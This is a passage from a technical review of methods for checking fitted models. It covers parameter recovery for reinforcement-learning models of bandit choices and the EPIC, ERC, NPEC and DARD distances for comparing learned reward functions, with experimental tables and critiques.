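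The methods all look for parameters that make the observed choices likely. Direct search maximizes the likelihood from five random starting points and keeps the best result. A Monte Carlo method samples from the probability distribution of the parameters given the choices. Zhu and colleagues' method, convex relaxation, first drops the requirement that the weights on past rewards shrink by a constant factor and requires only that they never increase with age. In this easier problem, any local optimum is also a global one, so a search can't get stuck at a worse solution. A second step finds the α and β whose weights are closest to the relaxed solution in L2 distance. The method's main advantage is speed. In the simplest setting, it took about 0.16 seconds per session, compared with 1.4 for Monte Carlo.

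The first metric is the KL divergence between the true and recovered choice probabilities, averaged over the 200 trials. The second is the L2 distance between the true and recovered parameters, which Zhu and colleagues calculate separately for α and β. The table gives median results for three of the settings. For comparison, it also gives the approximate error from always guessing the middle of the range.

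| Simulated agents | Method | Mean KL | L2 error in α | L2 error in β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, one α and β | Monte Carlo | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Two arms, one α and β | Convex relaxation | 0.004 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Two arms, one α and β | Direct search | 0.006 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Two arms, one α and β | Middle of the range | – | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Ten arms, one α and β | Monte Carlo | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
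| Ten arms, one α and β | Convex relaxation | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Ten arms, one α and β | Direct search | 0.009 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Ten arms, one α and β | Middle of the range | – | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Ten arms, separate α and β for each | Monte Carlo | 0.010 | 0.71 | 4.21 |
| Ten arms, separate α and β for each | Convex relaxation | 0.034 | 1.16 | 8.19 |
| Ten arms, separate α and β for each | Direct search | 0.034 | 1.02 | 5.94 |
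| Ten arms, separate α and β for each | Middle of the range | – | 0.91 | 4.56 |

A KL divergence of 0.004 is small, about what results from recovering a 70 per cent choice probability as 66 per cent. When all arms share one α and one β, both metrics rank the methods in the same order, and every method does much better than the guess on both.

When each of ten arms has its own parameters, convex relaxation and direct search have the same KL divergence, 0.034, but quite different errors in β. Both recover the parameters less accurately than the guess. Zhu and colleagues also ran direct search with eight standard optimisation algorithms. The median KL divergence was 0.033 or 0.034 for all eight, while the error in β ranged from 5.94 to 8.22.

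The reason is that many of these parameters barely affect the agent's choices. If an arm never gives a reward during the session, its value stays at zero whatever its α and β are, so an error in estimating them counts fully towards L2 without affecting KL. This is probably common, because the agents quickly settle on one arm. With β = 8, the value of an arm that keeps giving rewards approaches 8, and if the other nine are at zero, the agent then chooses it 99.7 per cent of the time.

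In the most complex ten-armed setting, with 20 learning rates and 20 sensitivities, convex relaxation has a KL divergence of 0.031 and L2 errors of 2.26 in α and 11.9 in β. Zhu and colleagues consider the parameter errors unimportant in practice because the mean error per parameter is below 1. But the learning rates all lie between 0 and 1, so a mean error below 1 doesn't show that they were recovered accurately. The claim is wrong for the sensitivities, because an L2 error of 11.9 over 20 numbers is a root-mean-square error of 2.7, on ranges only 5 wide. The fitted model would still predict choices well, but its learning rates are too inaccurate for comparing patients with controls.

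A close fit to the observed choices doesn't guarantee a low KL divergence either. The first step of convex relaxation fits those choices at least as well as any α and β could, because its looser weights include every such pair as a special case. But with ten arms and separate parameters, its KL divergence from the true policy was 0.09 after that step, and 0.034 after the second step restored the constant decay. The looser weights had presumably fitted some of the chance variation in the choices.

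### Parameter recovery

Cognitive modellers routinely run a smaller version of this test, called parameter recovery, before they interpret fits to real data. As Wilson and Collins describe it, the researcher simulates choices with known parameters, fits the same model to those choices, and plots the recovered values against the true ones. In their example, agents with random parameters make 1,000 choices between arms that pay 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Across 1,000 such simulations, the recovered and true values agree fairly well, but less so when β is very small or very large.

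Both limits follow from the softmax formula. Choices at β = 0 contain no information about α, and once β is very high, raising it further has no visible effect on choices. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025) simulated learners with β between 1 and 36 and found that recovery was good unless β was very low.

Researchers often summarise the plot with a correlation. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026), for example, simulated 200 agents on a bandit task and reported high correlations between true and estimated values for every parameter. But a correlation doesn't change if you add a constant to every estimate or multiply every estimate by a positive number. If the true values of β are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the recovered values are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the correlation is 1, although the L2 distance is 7.4 and every simulated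 participant looks far more consistent than they are. Drawing the line of equality on the plot makes this bias visible.

The correlation also depends on how widely the researcher spreads the true values. Suppose the estimates of β have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is about 0.71. If the true values have a standard deviation of 3, it rises to 0.95, even though the errors are the same size. Wilson and Collins therefore advise matching the simulated range to values fitted to real participants, or to values from earlier studies if there are no fits yet.

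Error in the parameter's own units has the opposite weakness, because it is hard to judge without knowing the scale. *To learn or not to learn?* (2026), a study of movement learning in home rehabilitation, reports both this error and R². The root-mean-square error was 14.4 for the forgetting time constant and at most 0.48 for the other parameters, but the time constant's R² of 0.903 was close to theirs. According to the study, this suggests that the order of the estimates is reliable even where their size is not. A reliable order is enough to tell whether one patient forgets faster than another, but perhaps not to schedule their sessions.

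A low correlation between true and recovered values is easier to interpret than a high one. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* (2026) simulated 1,000 agents and obtained correlations of 0.91, 0.57 and 0.04 for three scaling factors in its model. Estimates of the third factor are almost unrelated to its true values, so differences in those estimates between real participants would be meaningless.

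Wilson and Collins also recommend correlating the recovered parameters with each other. If the true α and β were independent but the recovered ones are not, the fit is trading one off against the other. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025) reports an example. All the parameters of its two-armed bandit model recovered reasonably well, yet two of them, for value-guided and random exploration, had a correlation of −0.79. The study warns that the parameters may be partly redundant. If anxious people scored high on one and low on the other, the pattern could be a result of the model rather than a trait of those people.

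### Participants who don't follow the model

Parameter recovery uses the same model to produce the data and to fit them, so it can't detect a wrong assumption that both steps share. The 2022 study that fixed α at 0.06 reports recovery correlations above 0.99, but its simulated participants all learned at that rate too. If a real participant's rate was 0.12, the fit would match the early choices by roughly doubling β, and the recovery correlations would be just as high. The researchers guarded against this by repeating their model comparison with six learning rates between 0.01 and 0.20.

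The whole learning rule can be wrong in the same way. Wilson and Collins describe an alternative called the choice kernel, an agent that tends to repeat its recent actions whether or not they were rewarded. It updates a habit strength for each arm with the same formula used for values, except that the signal is 1 when the agent chooses the arm rather than when it receives a reward. If every choice is rewarded, the two signals are identical, and a pure habit produces exactly the same choices as reward learning in Zhu and colleagues' version of the model. The fit then returns an α and a β for a participant who isn't learning from rewards at all. Only unrewarded choices can reveal the difference, because they strengthen the habit but lower the learned value.

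Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, show that a parameter can be recovered well in one task without measuring a general trait of the person. They gave 548 people five tasks, including a four-armed bandit, and fitted five models to each task. Recovery for the best models was mostly good or excellent, although the correlation for reward sensitivity in a reward bias task was only 0.46. The estimates were also fairly stable for the 115 people who came back two weeks later. But parameters that should measure the same thing in different tasks were mostly unrelated, except for some that act like inverse temperatures. A person's fitted learning rate in one task therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how fast they learn in another, even when the estimate is precise and repeatable.

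Comparing rival models on real choices helps because a habit model should predict the choices after misses better than a reward model if habit drives them. The comparison needs care because each choice depends on the ones before it. *Model selection for behavioral learning data and applications to contextual bandits* (2025) offers two methods for such data, with theoretical bounds on their error. Neither can identify the right model if it isn't among the candidates.

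Researchers can also measure the learning rate without fitting choices. *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown* (2013) describes a task that lets them calculate it directly on single trials and compare it with the fitted value. If a participant predicts 40, sees 60 and then predicts 50, the prediction has moved halfway to the outcome, so α on that trial is 0.5. The calculation doesn't involve β, so α can't trade off against it.

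## EPIC: comparing learned rewards in a maze

A bandit learner has only a few parameters, but the learned reward for a simulated robot is usually a neural network that scores every combination of position, speed and movement. Researchers can't work out the best policy for such a reward by hand, so they usually train a new agent on it by reinforcement learning (RL), which improves a policy by trial and error, and see how the agent behaves. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and argue that it can make a good reward look bad or a bad one look good.

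Testing a learned reward by training an agent on it gives a false negative when the reward is right but the training fails. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that when a trained agent misses its goal, it is often unclear whether the reward or the RL algorithm caused the failure. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that the result also depends on the choice of algorithm and on chance events in the environment.

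Testing a learned reward by the agent's behaviour gives a false positive when a wrong reward produces the right behaviour. Suppose an agent can go to state A, B or C, and the user likes A best and C least. If the learned reward ranks A first but C above B, the agent still goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C instead of B.

Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the learned reward with the true one directly, using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC ignores potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant, which leave the optimal policies the same. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), it was the first direct comparison to ignore these changes without training a policy.

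### Removing the potential

The first step replaces each reward with a standard version, the canonically shaped reward:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ E[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γ E[R(S, A, S′)].

S and S′ are independent random draws from the same distribution over states, and A is a random draw from a distribution over actions. E[R(s, A, S′)] is therefore the average reward for a step out of state s, and the last term is a constant.

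Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every transition. If Φ̄ is the average potential, its effect on each term is as follows:

| Term | What shaping adds |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γ E[R(s′, A, S′)] | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) |
| − E[R(s, A, S′)] | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| − γ E[R(S, A, S′)] | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |
| Total | 0 |

The total is zero for any potential. The cancellation requires S and S′ to have the same distribution, because otherwise their average potentials would differ.

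For the robot on the river bank, the original reward is 1 for every step at the charger, and the shaped version is 1 for arriving there. With γ = 0.5 and equal weights on all states and actions, both rewards have the same canonical form, which is 1/3 for any transition that ends at the charger and −1/6 for any other. For a step from the bank to the charger, the original reward gives 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 0 − 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/3. The shaped reward gives 1 + 0.5 × (−2/3) − 1/3 − 0, which is also 1/3.

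The −2/3 is the average shaped reward for a step out of the charger. It includes a penalty of 1 for leaving, although the robot can never leave. Gleave and colleagues include such transitions because they may become possible in another environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is inaccurate on transitions outside its training data.

### From correlation to distance

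The second step compares the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, which is a weighted set of transitions. If ρ is their Pearson correlation over that set, then

EPIC = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 1, 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when the correlation is −1. A distance above 0.71 means the learned reward tends to be high where the true one is low.

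The EPIC distance is an L2 distance, equal to half the root-mean-square difference between two rewards after their potential shaping, mean and scale are removed. If x and y are the canonical rewards, each shifted to mean 0 and scaled to standard deviation 1, then the average of (x − y)² is 1 + 1 − 2ρ, which is four times the square of the EPIC distance.

Gleave and colleagues also describe a version that divides each canonical reward by its L2 norm without subtracting the mean. Their proof that this version equals EPIC requires the canonical rewards to average zero over the coverage distribution. The average is zero if the coverage distribution draws s, a and s′ independently from the distributions used in the first step. It is generally not zero for transitions from an agent's behaviour, and the two versions then differ.

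In the three-action problem with true rewards (1, 0, −1), canonicalisation only subtracts the mean. With equal weights on the actions, the estimates (6, 5, 4) and (3, 0, −3) have an EPIC distance of zero, and (0.4, 0.5, −1) has a distance of 0.29. The estimate (1, −1, 0), which contains the same error as the agent that prefers C to B, has a distance of 0.5.

So EPIC rates (0.4, 0.5, −1) as the better of the last two, although an agent acting on it picks the wrong action and an agent acting on (1, −1, 0) picks the right one. If the first action became unavailable, (0.4, 0.5, −1) would lead the agent to the better of the two remaining actions and (1, −1, 0) would lead it to the worse one. EPIC measures agreement across all the actions, whereas regret in one environment depends only on what the agent does there.

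EPIC also gives a nonzero distance between rewards that differ by S′-redistribution, such as the robot's charger reward and the flat reward of 0.8 for crossing the bridge. If the coverage distribution weights all states and actions equally and uses the robot's real transitions, the distance between these two rewards is 0.52. This distance is a useful warning because the flat reward leads to wrong predictions once the bridge decays.

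EPIC is a pseudometric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality, which helps when the true reward is slow to compute. Researchers can build a faster approximation once and check that its EPIC distance from the true reward is at most ε. Any learned reward's distance from the true reward is then within ε of its distance from the approximation.

### Four rewards on a 3 × 3 grid

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the EPIC distance with four hand-written rewards for an agent that moves around nine squares. One reward, Dense, is a rescaled and shaped copy of another, Sparse, so the distance between them is 0 even though they look quite different.

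The other two, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, so a rollout test on that grid could fail to distinguish them. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.85. The difference matters if the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction. Under Cliff, a slip from the middle row can bring a penalty of 4, so the best policy is to walk along the top row instead, for a penalty of 1.

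*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) treats this kind of result as a flaw. In one of the paper's tests, EPIC gave one IRL method a much lower distance than the others, and the paper suggests that EPIC may wrongly rate rewards as different when their optimal policies are similar. The objection is fair if the agent will only act in the environment where it was tested. Path and Cliff show why a researcher who expects the environment to change would want EPIC to distinguish such rewards.

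### Two rival measures

Researchers had no established alternatives to compare EPIC with, so Gleave and colleagues devised two.

Episode return correlation (ERC) adds up each reward over whole episodes and takes the Pearson distance between the two sets of totals. It is easy to compute, and it ignores shaping if every episode starts in the same state and ends in the same state. If the starting state varies, ERC no longer ignores shaping, because shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from each total. If both rewards have a very large potential at one of the starting states, both totals depend mostly on where the episode began, so unrelated rewards look almost identical. If those potentials have opposite signs, equivalent rewards look like opposites.

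Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) measures the distance from the second reward to the closest shaped and rescaled version of the first, then divides it by the distance from a reward of zero to the second reward. The division is necessary because a search over versions of both rewards would always give a distance of zero, since any reward can be scaled down towards zero.

NPEC isn't symmetric. Gleave and colleagues give an example with no discounting and two states that the agent never leaves. One reward gives 0 and 2 in the two states, and the other gives 1 in both. Halving the first reward gives 0 and 1, which matches the second reward in one state, so NPEC from the first reward to the second is 0.5. No rescaling of the second reward is closer to the first than the zero reward is, so NPEC in the other direction is 1.

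The larger problem is that, outside small grids, NPEC needs gradient descent to find the nearest version, and the search may stop too early. In a task where an agent accelerates along a line towards the origin, Gleave and colleagues compared a reward for being near the origin with a shaped copy of it. The EPIC distance between the two was less than 0.001. The NPEC distance was 0.58 because of search error, and the ERC distance was 0.56 because the starting positions varied.

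For 25 comparisons on this task, a quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds and produced 95 per cent confidence intervals no wider than 0.023. NPEC took more than eight hours, with intervals up to 0.32 wide. Training policies with a standard RL algorithm would have taken about four hours.

ERC did better than EPIC in one respect. For a simulated hopping robot, the EPIC distance between every running reward and every backflipping reward was about 0.71. ERC gave lower distances when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel, which seems to be a real similarity that the EPIC distances did not reflect.

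### Learned rewards in PointMaze

The main experiment uses PointMaze, a task in which a simulated point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The task comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced AIRL. AIRL trains a policy, called the generator, to imitate an expert, and together with it trains a reward to distinguish the expert's steps from the generator's.

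Gleave and colleagues tested four learned rewards. One came from regression on the true reward values, and one from comparisons between pairs of short trajectories, labeled using the true reward. The other two came from AIRL, with a reward that depended either on the state alone or on the state and action. AIRL learned only from expert demonstrations, so the comparison is better evidence about the distances than about which learning method is best.

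They computed each distance under three coverage distributions: transitions from an agent acting at random, from an expert, and from a mixture that had a 5 per cent chance of switching between the two at each step. They then trained new policies on each reward, with nine random seeds, in the original maze and in a version with the wall moved. The table gives the average true return; values closer to zero are better.

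| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, expert coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
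| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC predicts the returns well, except for Mirage, which Gleave and colleagues designed to have misleading distances. Policies trained on the two learned rewards with distances of 0.1 or less are nearly expert in both mazes, while those trained on the two with distances above 0.4 do poorly. EPIC ranks the four learned rewards in the same order under all three coverage distributions. Distance and regret also fell together as the reward models trained.

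The comparison covers only four learned rewards, which fall into two well-separated groups. Within the better group, EPIC doesn't predict the order in the changed maze, where the policy trained on the preference reward did better than those trained on either the regression reward or the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward can only do worse than one trained on a learned reward if its own training fell short, and this kind of noise affects the rollout method.

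NPEC and ERC depend more on coverage than EPIC does. Under random coverage, the NPEC distance from the true reward is 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for the preference reward, but under expert coverage it is only twice as large. The ratio falls from 22 to about 1.5 for ERC and from 8 to 5 for EPIC.

The AIRL results show that a learned reward can look good or bad depending on which policy is used to evaluate it. The generator trained alongside the state-only reward had a return of −5.43, close to expert level, so a researcher who looked only at the generator would conclude that the reward was good. But a new policy trained on the same reward got −27.3. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward is reasonable for the transitions the generator makes but wrong for those a policy makes early in training. The reward's EPIC distance of 0.572 reflects that failure.

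This result doesn't show how well AIRL works in general. In the 2017 paper, the state-only version of AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal after the walls moved. Gleave and colleagues used a different implementation, with mostly default settings, and kept the best of five training runs. An EPIC distance applies to one trained reward, and another run of the same method might produce a much better reward.

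### Mirage

Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a larger reward than at the goal. An agent that optimises Mirage heads for that spot and gets a return of −30.4.

The expert almost never goes near this spot, so under expert coverage Mirage has an EPIC distance of only 0.00005. The true reward has the same distance from itself, which is nonzero only because of sampling error. Even under random coverage, Mirage's distance is 0.017, half that of the regression reward. Only the mixture visits the spot often enough to reveal the problem, and the distance then rises to 0.397.

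Under expert coverage, the upper end of the confidence interval is still below 0.0001, because the interval measures only the sampling error within the chosen coverage distribution. It does not show whether the rewards differ in places that the distribution leaves out.

Gleave and colleagues point out that any black-box test, including the rollout method, can only detect errors on transitions that it visits. RL trains a policy to reach transitions where the learned reward is high, so it tends to find errors that exaggerate the reward. A fixed coverage distribution includes those transitions only by luck or design. EPIC is therefore better used alongside a trained policy than in place of one.

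The paper also reports results for four deliberately bad coverage distributions. One confined a random agent to a tiny square away from the goal. The regression reward is very close to the true reward under normal coverage, but here its distance was 0.705, almost the same as the 0.713 for state-only AIRL. The true reward probably varies so little within the square that small errors dominate the correlation. In another, the agent always went to the corner opposite the goal, and the two AIRL rewards swapped places. The order of the four learned rewards thus changed in two of the four cases, although the paper's text mentions only one.

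Gleave and colleagues give a rule of thumb in their conference slides that narrow coverage makes rewards look more similar than they are, and broad coverage makes them look less similar. Mirage fits the first half of the rule, but the regression reward in the tiny square shows that narrow coverage can also make rewards look too different.

### The regret bound

EPIC comes with a guarantee. Take an agent that follows an optimal policy for the learned reward instead of one for the true reward R. Its regret is at most

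16 K ‖R‖₂ × EPIC / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the two optimal policies' behavior. At every time step, no transition may be more than K times as likely under either policy as in the coverage distribution.

The proof first bounds regret by the average absolute difference between two rewards, multiplied by 2K/(1 − γ), because any policy's return changes by at most the total difference in reward along its path. The proof then applies this bound to the scaled canonical rewards, using the link between EPIC and L2. Converting back to the original reward's scale multiplies the bound by a further factor of up to 4.

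The guarantee holds even if the transitions change, as long as the coverage distribution includes the new ones. It also implies that regret goes to zero as the EPIC distance does. Gleave and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous tasks such as PointMaze, provided the rewards are smooth.

The bound is very loose, however. The 3 × 3 grid has 9 states and 5 actions, which gives 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 combinations of state, action and next state. If the coverage distribution weights them all equally, K can be as high as 405. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is then 16 × 405 × 100 = 648,000.

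If every reward is either 1 or −1, one policy's return can be at most 200 below another's, so the bound adds information only if the EPIC distance is below about 0.0003. That is far below the 0.036 that counted as an excellent result in PointMaze.

Leaving out impossible transitions tightens the bound. If every move succeeds, only 45 combinations can occur, and the multiplier falls to 72,000. Gleave and colleagues used this coverage to get the distance of 0.27 between Path and Cliff. But that coverage gives no weight to slips, so no finite K exists for the slippery grid. The theorem therefore doesn't cover that grid, which is the only case where the two rewards lead to different behaviour.

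The bound also works in only one direction, since a large EPIC distance can't guarantee a large loss in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same return, so regret is zero for any learned reward. EPIC also fails a stricter test that divides regret by the range of achievable returns, and the later STARC metrics address this weakness.

### Reading EPIC scores in later work

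Researchers still report EPIC, often in a simpler form. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that if a reward depends only on the next state, its canonical version is the reward minus a constant, so the EPIC distance can be computed from the correlation between the raw rewards alone.

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this shortcut to score predicted progress on tasks and averages the distance over trajectories. If the correlation is computed separately for each trajectory, shifts and changes of scale between trajectories don't affect the score. A predictor could then order the steps within each trajectory perfectly but fail to tell a successful trajectory from a failed one.

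Rewards learned from demonstrations typically have much larger distances than the best values in PointMaze. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) groups demonstrations by behaviour and learns a separate reward for each group. On four simulated robot tasks, its best distances ranged from 0.34 to 0.58, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the best version of a rival method on each task. A distance of 0.34 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77 with the true reward, and a distance of 0.58 to a correlation of about 0.34.

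On a fifth task, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, their method split the demonstrations by whether the elbow bent up or down. Each learned reward penalised the other elbow position, which the true reward ignores. The EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.71, no better than for an unrelated reward. Taking the higher of the two learned rewards at each step lowered it to 0.54. A reward can therefore get a poor EPIC score because it fits one way of doing the task too narrowly.

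*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered the EPIC distance in every environment it tested, and interprets this as an improvement in the reward itself. The largest recent test found no link between a lower EPIC distance and better-trained policies.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that test for systems that use language models to write reward functions as code, train policies on them and revise the code. On ten robot-arm tasks, the generated rewards had average EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But the rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on four movement tasks.

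This conflicts less directly with the PointMaze result than it seems to. The PointMaze rewards ranged from nearly perfect to worse than unrelated, whereas these were all the best candidates from their round and fairly close to the benchmark's reward. The coverage also came only from competent policies, the condition under which Mirage looked perfect.

The link may also be weak because EPIC ignores shaping, which can change how quickly an RL algorithm finds the optimal policy. The EPIC distance between Sparse and Dense is zero, but an agent trained on Sparse, which gives a reward only at the goal, may take far longer to learn the way there.

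## DARD and SRRD: which transitions a reward comparison should count

To remove shaping, EPIC evaluates both rewards on steps between randomly paired states, including steps that no agent could take. A hand-written reward usually gives a sensible value for any pair. But a neural network trained on a robot's recorded movements has no training examples of the robot teleporting across the room, so its output for such an out-of-distribution step could be anything. EPIC averages over these outputs, so they distort the canonical reward of possible transitions too.

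*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) described this problem and proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). DARD uses a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, to keep the transitions it averages over close to ones that can happen.

### DARD's formula

DARD's canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ E[R(s′, A, S″)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γ E[R(S′, A, S″)].

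A is a random action, S′ is a state that the transition model predicts after a random action in s, and S″ is one it predicts after a random action in s′. EPIC instead draws its random states from one distribution that doesn't depend on s or s′. The rest of the calculation is the same.

| Term | Steps that EPIC uses | Steps that DARD uses |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | The transition itself | The transition itself |
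| Average reward for leaving s′ | From s′ to any state | From s′ to states that can follow s′ |
| Average reward for leaving s | From s to any state | From s to states that can follow s |
| Average reward between two random states | From any state to any state | From states that can follow s to states that can follow s′ |

The last row can still include impossible steps, because a state that can follow s′ may not be reachable from a state that can follow s. Restricting that row to reachable states would stop the shaping from cancelling, because the second term adds γ² times the average potential of S″ and the last term has to subtract the same amount. As written, the formula cancels shaping for any transition model, even an inaccurate one.

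### Two errors on impossible steps

The robot on the river bank can never leave the shed or the charger once it reaches them. Suppose two learned rewards are right about every possible transition, but each is wrong about one impossible transition. The first gives 4 instead of 1 for a jump from the charger to the bank, and the second gives 3 instead of 0 for a jump from the shed to the charger. Neither error can affect the robot's behaviour. The distances below use γ = 0.5, the robot's real transitions, and equal weights on all states and actions.

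| Error in the learned reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jump from charger to bank | 0.54 | 0 |
| Jump from shed to charger | 0.41 | 0.88 |

The error on the jump to the bank raises the average reward for leaving the charger from 1 to 2. EPIC therefore subtracts too much from the reward for staying at the charger, and the canonical value for staying there falls from 1/3 to −1/3, the same as the value for staying in the shed. DARD ignores this jump because no action leads to the bank.

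DARD uses the jump from the shed to the charger. When the robot crosses the bridge successfully, S″ is the charger, but S′ may be the shed, since the robot could have walked there instead. The resulting distance of 0.88 is worse than the 0.71 expected for unrelated rewards.

An impossible step can also make different rewards look alike. If one reward gives 1 at the charger and another gives −1, but both give 100 for the impossible jump from the shed, their DARD distance is only 0.008. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that DARD was introduced without a regret bound. This example shows that any such bound would have to account for rewards for impossible steps.

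The robot is a hard case because its three states have nothing in common. For a simulated arm that moves a little at each step, the impossible steps in DARD's last term are only slightly too long, so a network's output for them is probably close to correct. Wulfe and colleagues found that their learned rewards were not very sensitive to such steps.

### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

DARD was tested in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent moves toward a random goal while avoiding moving balls, and receives a reward when it gets close enough to the goal. In Reacher, a robot arm receives a bonus for reaching a target and is penalized for its distance from the target and for large actions.

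They compared the true reward with five others:

- **Shaped:** the true reward plus potential shaping based on distance to the goal.
- **Feasibility:** the shaped reward on possible steps and random noise on impossible ones.
- **Regression:** a neural network trained to reproduce the shaped reward on recorded steps.
- **Shuffled regression:** the same kind of network, trained on starting states paired with random actions and next states, to match the steps EPIC uses. The paper calls it Regress out-of-distribution.
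- **Preferences:** a network trained on comparisons between trajectories, labelled using the true reward.

For each reward, they calculated distances over two coverage distributions, one from an agent acting at random and one from an expert. They then trained a policy on the reward and measured the policy's true return. The values in the tables are averages over five complete runs. Where a cell has two distances, the first is for random coverage and the second is for expert coverage.

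| Bouncing Balls | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9.6 |
| Shaped | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 12.0 |
| Feasibility | 0.642 / 0.601 | 0 / 0 | 12.2 |
| Shuffled regression | 0.014 / 0.006 | 0.012 / 0.010 | 11.9 |
| Regression | 0.690 / 0.613 | 0.028 / 0.013 | 12.0 |
| Preferences | 0.697 / 0.650 | 0.110 / 0.060 | 10.8 |

| Reacher | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
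| True reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0.529 / 0.221 | 0 / 0 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 0.027 / 0.061 | 0.031 / 0.130 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.182 / 0.175 | 0.050 / 0.184 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.165 / 0.170 | 0.064 / 0.251 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the regression reward trains a good policy, but EPIC rates it as almost unrelated to the true reward. A possible reason comes from the feasibility reward, where the noise averages out to about zero, so the terms that should remove the shaping have almost no effect. EPIC puts that reward at a distance of 0.642 from the true one, the same as the plain Pearson distance with the shaping left in.

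The two regression rewards are the clearest evidence that impossible steps cause the problem. They have the same target and lead to similar returns, but training on shuffled steps cuts the EPIC distance from 0.690 to 0.014 in Bouncing Balls and from 0.182 to 0.027 in Reacher. This training is impractical as a remedy because it needs correct rewards for impossible steps, which a person labelling real recordings couldn't supply. In Reacher it also lowers the DARD distance, which suggests that the impossible steps DARD still includes inflate its distance somewhat there.

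The size of the effect in Bouncing Balls is partly due to the test's design. Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the networks inputs that tend to cause errors on impossible steps, such as the squared distance between the positions before and after the step.

In Reacher, the preference reward led to a return of only 32.8. DARD correctly ranks it below both regression rewards, whereas EPIC puts it slightly closer to the true reward than the ordinary regression reward. But DARD distances give little idea of how bad a reward is. Under random coverage, the preference reward's distance is 0.064 in Reacher, where its policy largely failed, and 0.110 in Bouncing Balls, where its policy did better than the one trained on the true reward. A DARD distance is therefore only meaningful when compared with others from the same environment and coverage.

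The evidence for DARD's ranking is also thin, because it comes from a few learned rewards, only one of which clearly failed. Even the plain Pearson distance, which isn't invariant to reward shaping, ranks the preference reward last in three of the four combinations of environment and coverage.

A broader test used 128 random mixtures of Reacher's three reward components. Low DARD distances generally went with high returns, but both depended heavily on whether the mixture rewarded or penalised reaching the target. Some rewards with low distances still had low returns because they gave so little guidance that training failed.

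### Errors in the transition model

Wulfe and colleagues also calculated DARD with transition models learned from data. This hardly changed the distances in Bouncing Balls. In Reacher under expert coverage, the distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143 for the regression reward and from 0.251 to 0.210 for the preference reward.

These lower values came from errors in the learned model. The expert's arm spends most of its time near the target, where a small movement can gain or lose the bonus. The model predicted movements that were too large and so put the arm clearly outside the bonus zone, where the rewards were easier to predict. The distances therefore gave too little weight to the places where the rewards differed.

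Similarly, if a transition model for self-driving cars never predicts collisions, DARD may give a distance of zero between two rewards that differ only on collisions. The difference would still show up if the coverage data included some collisions, because the formula's first term uses the recorded transition itself.

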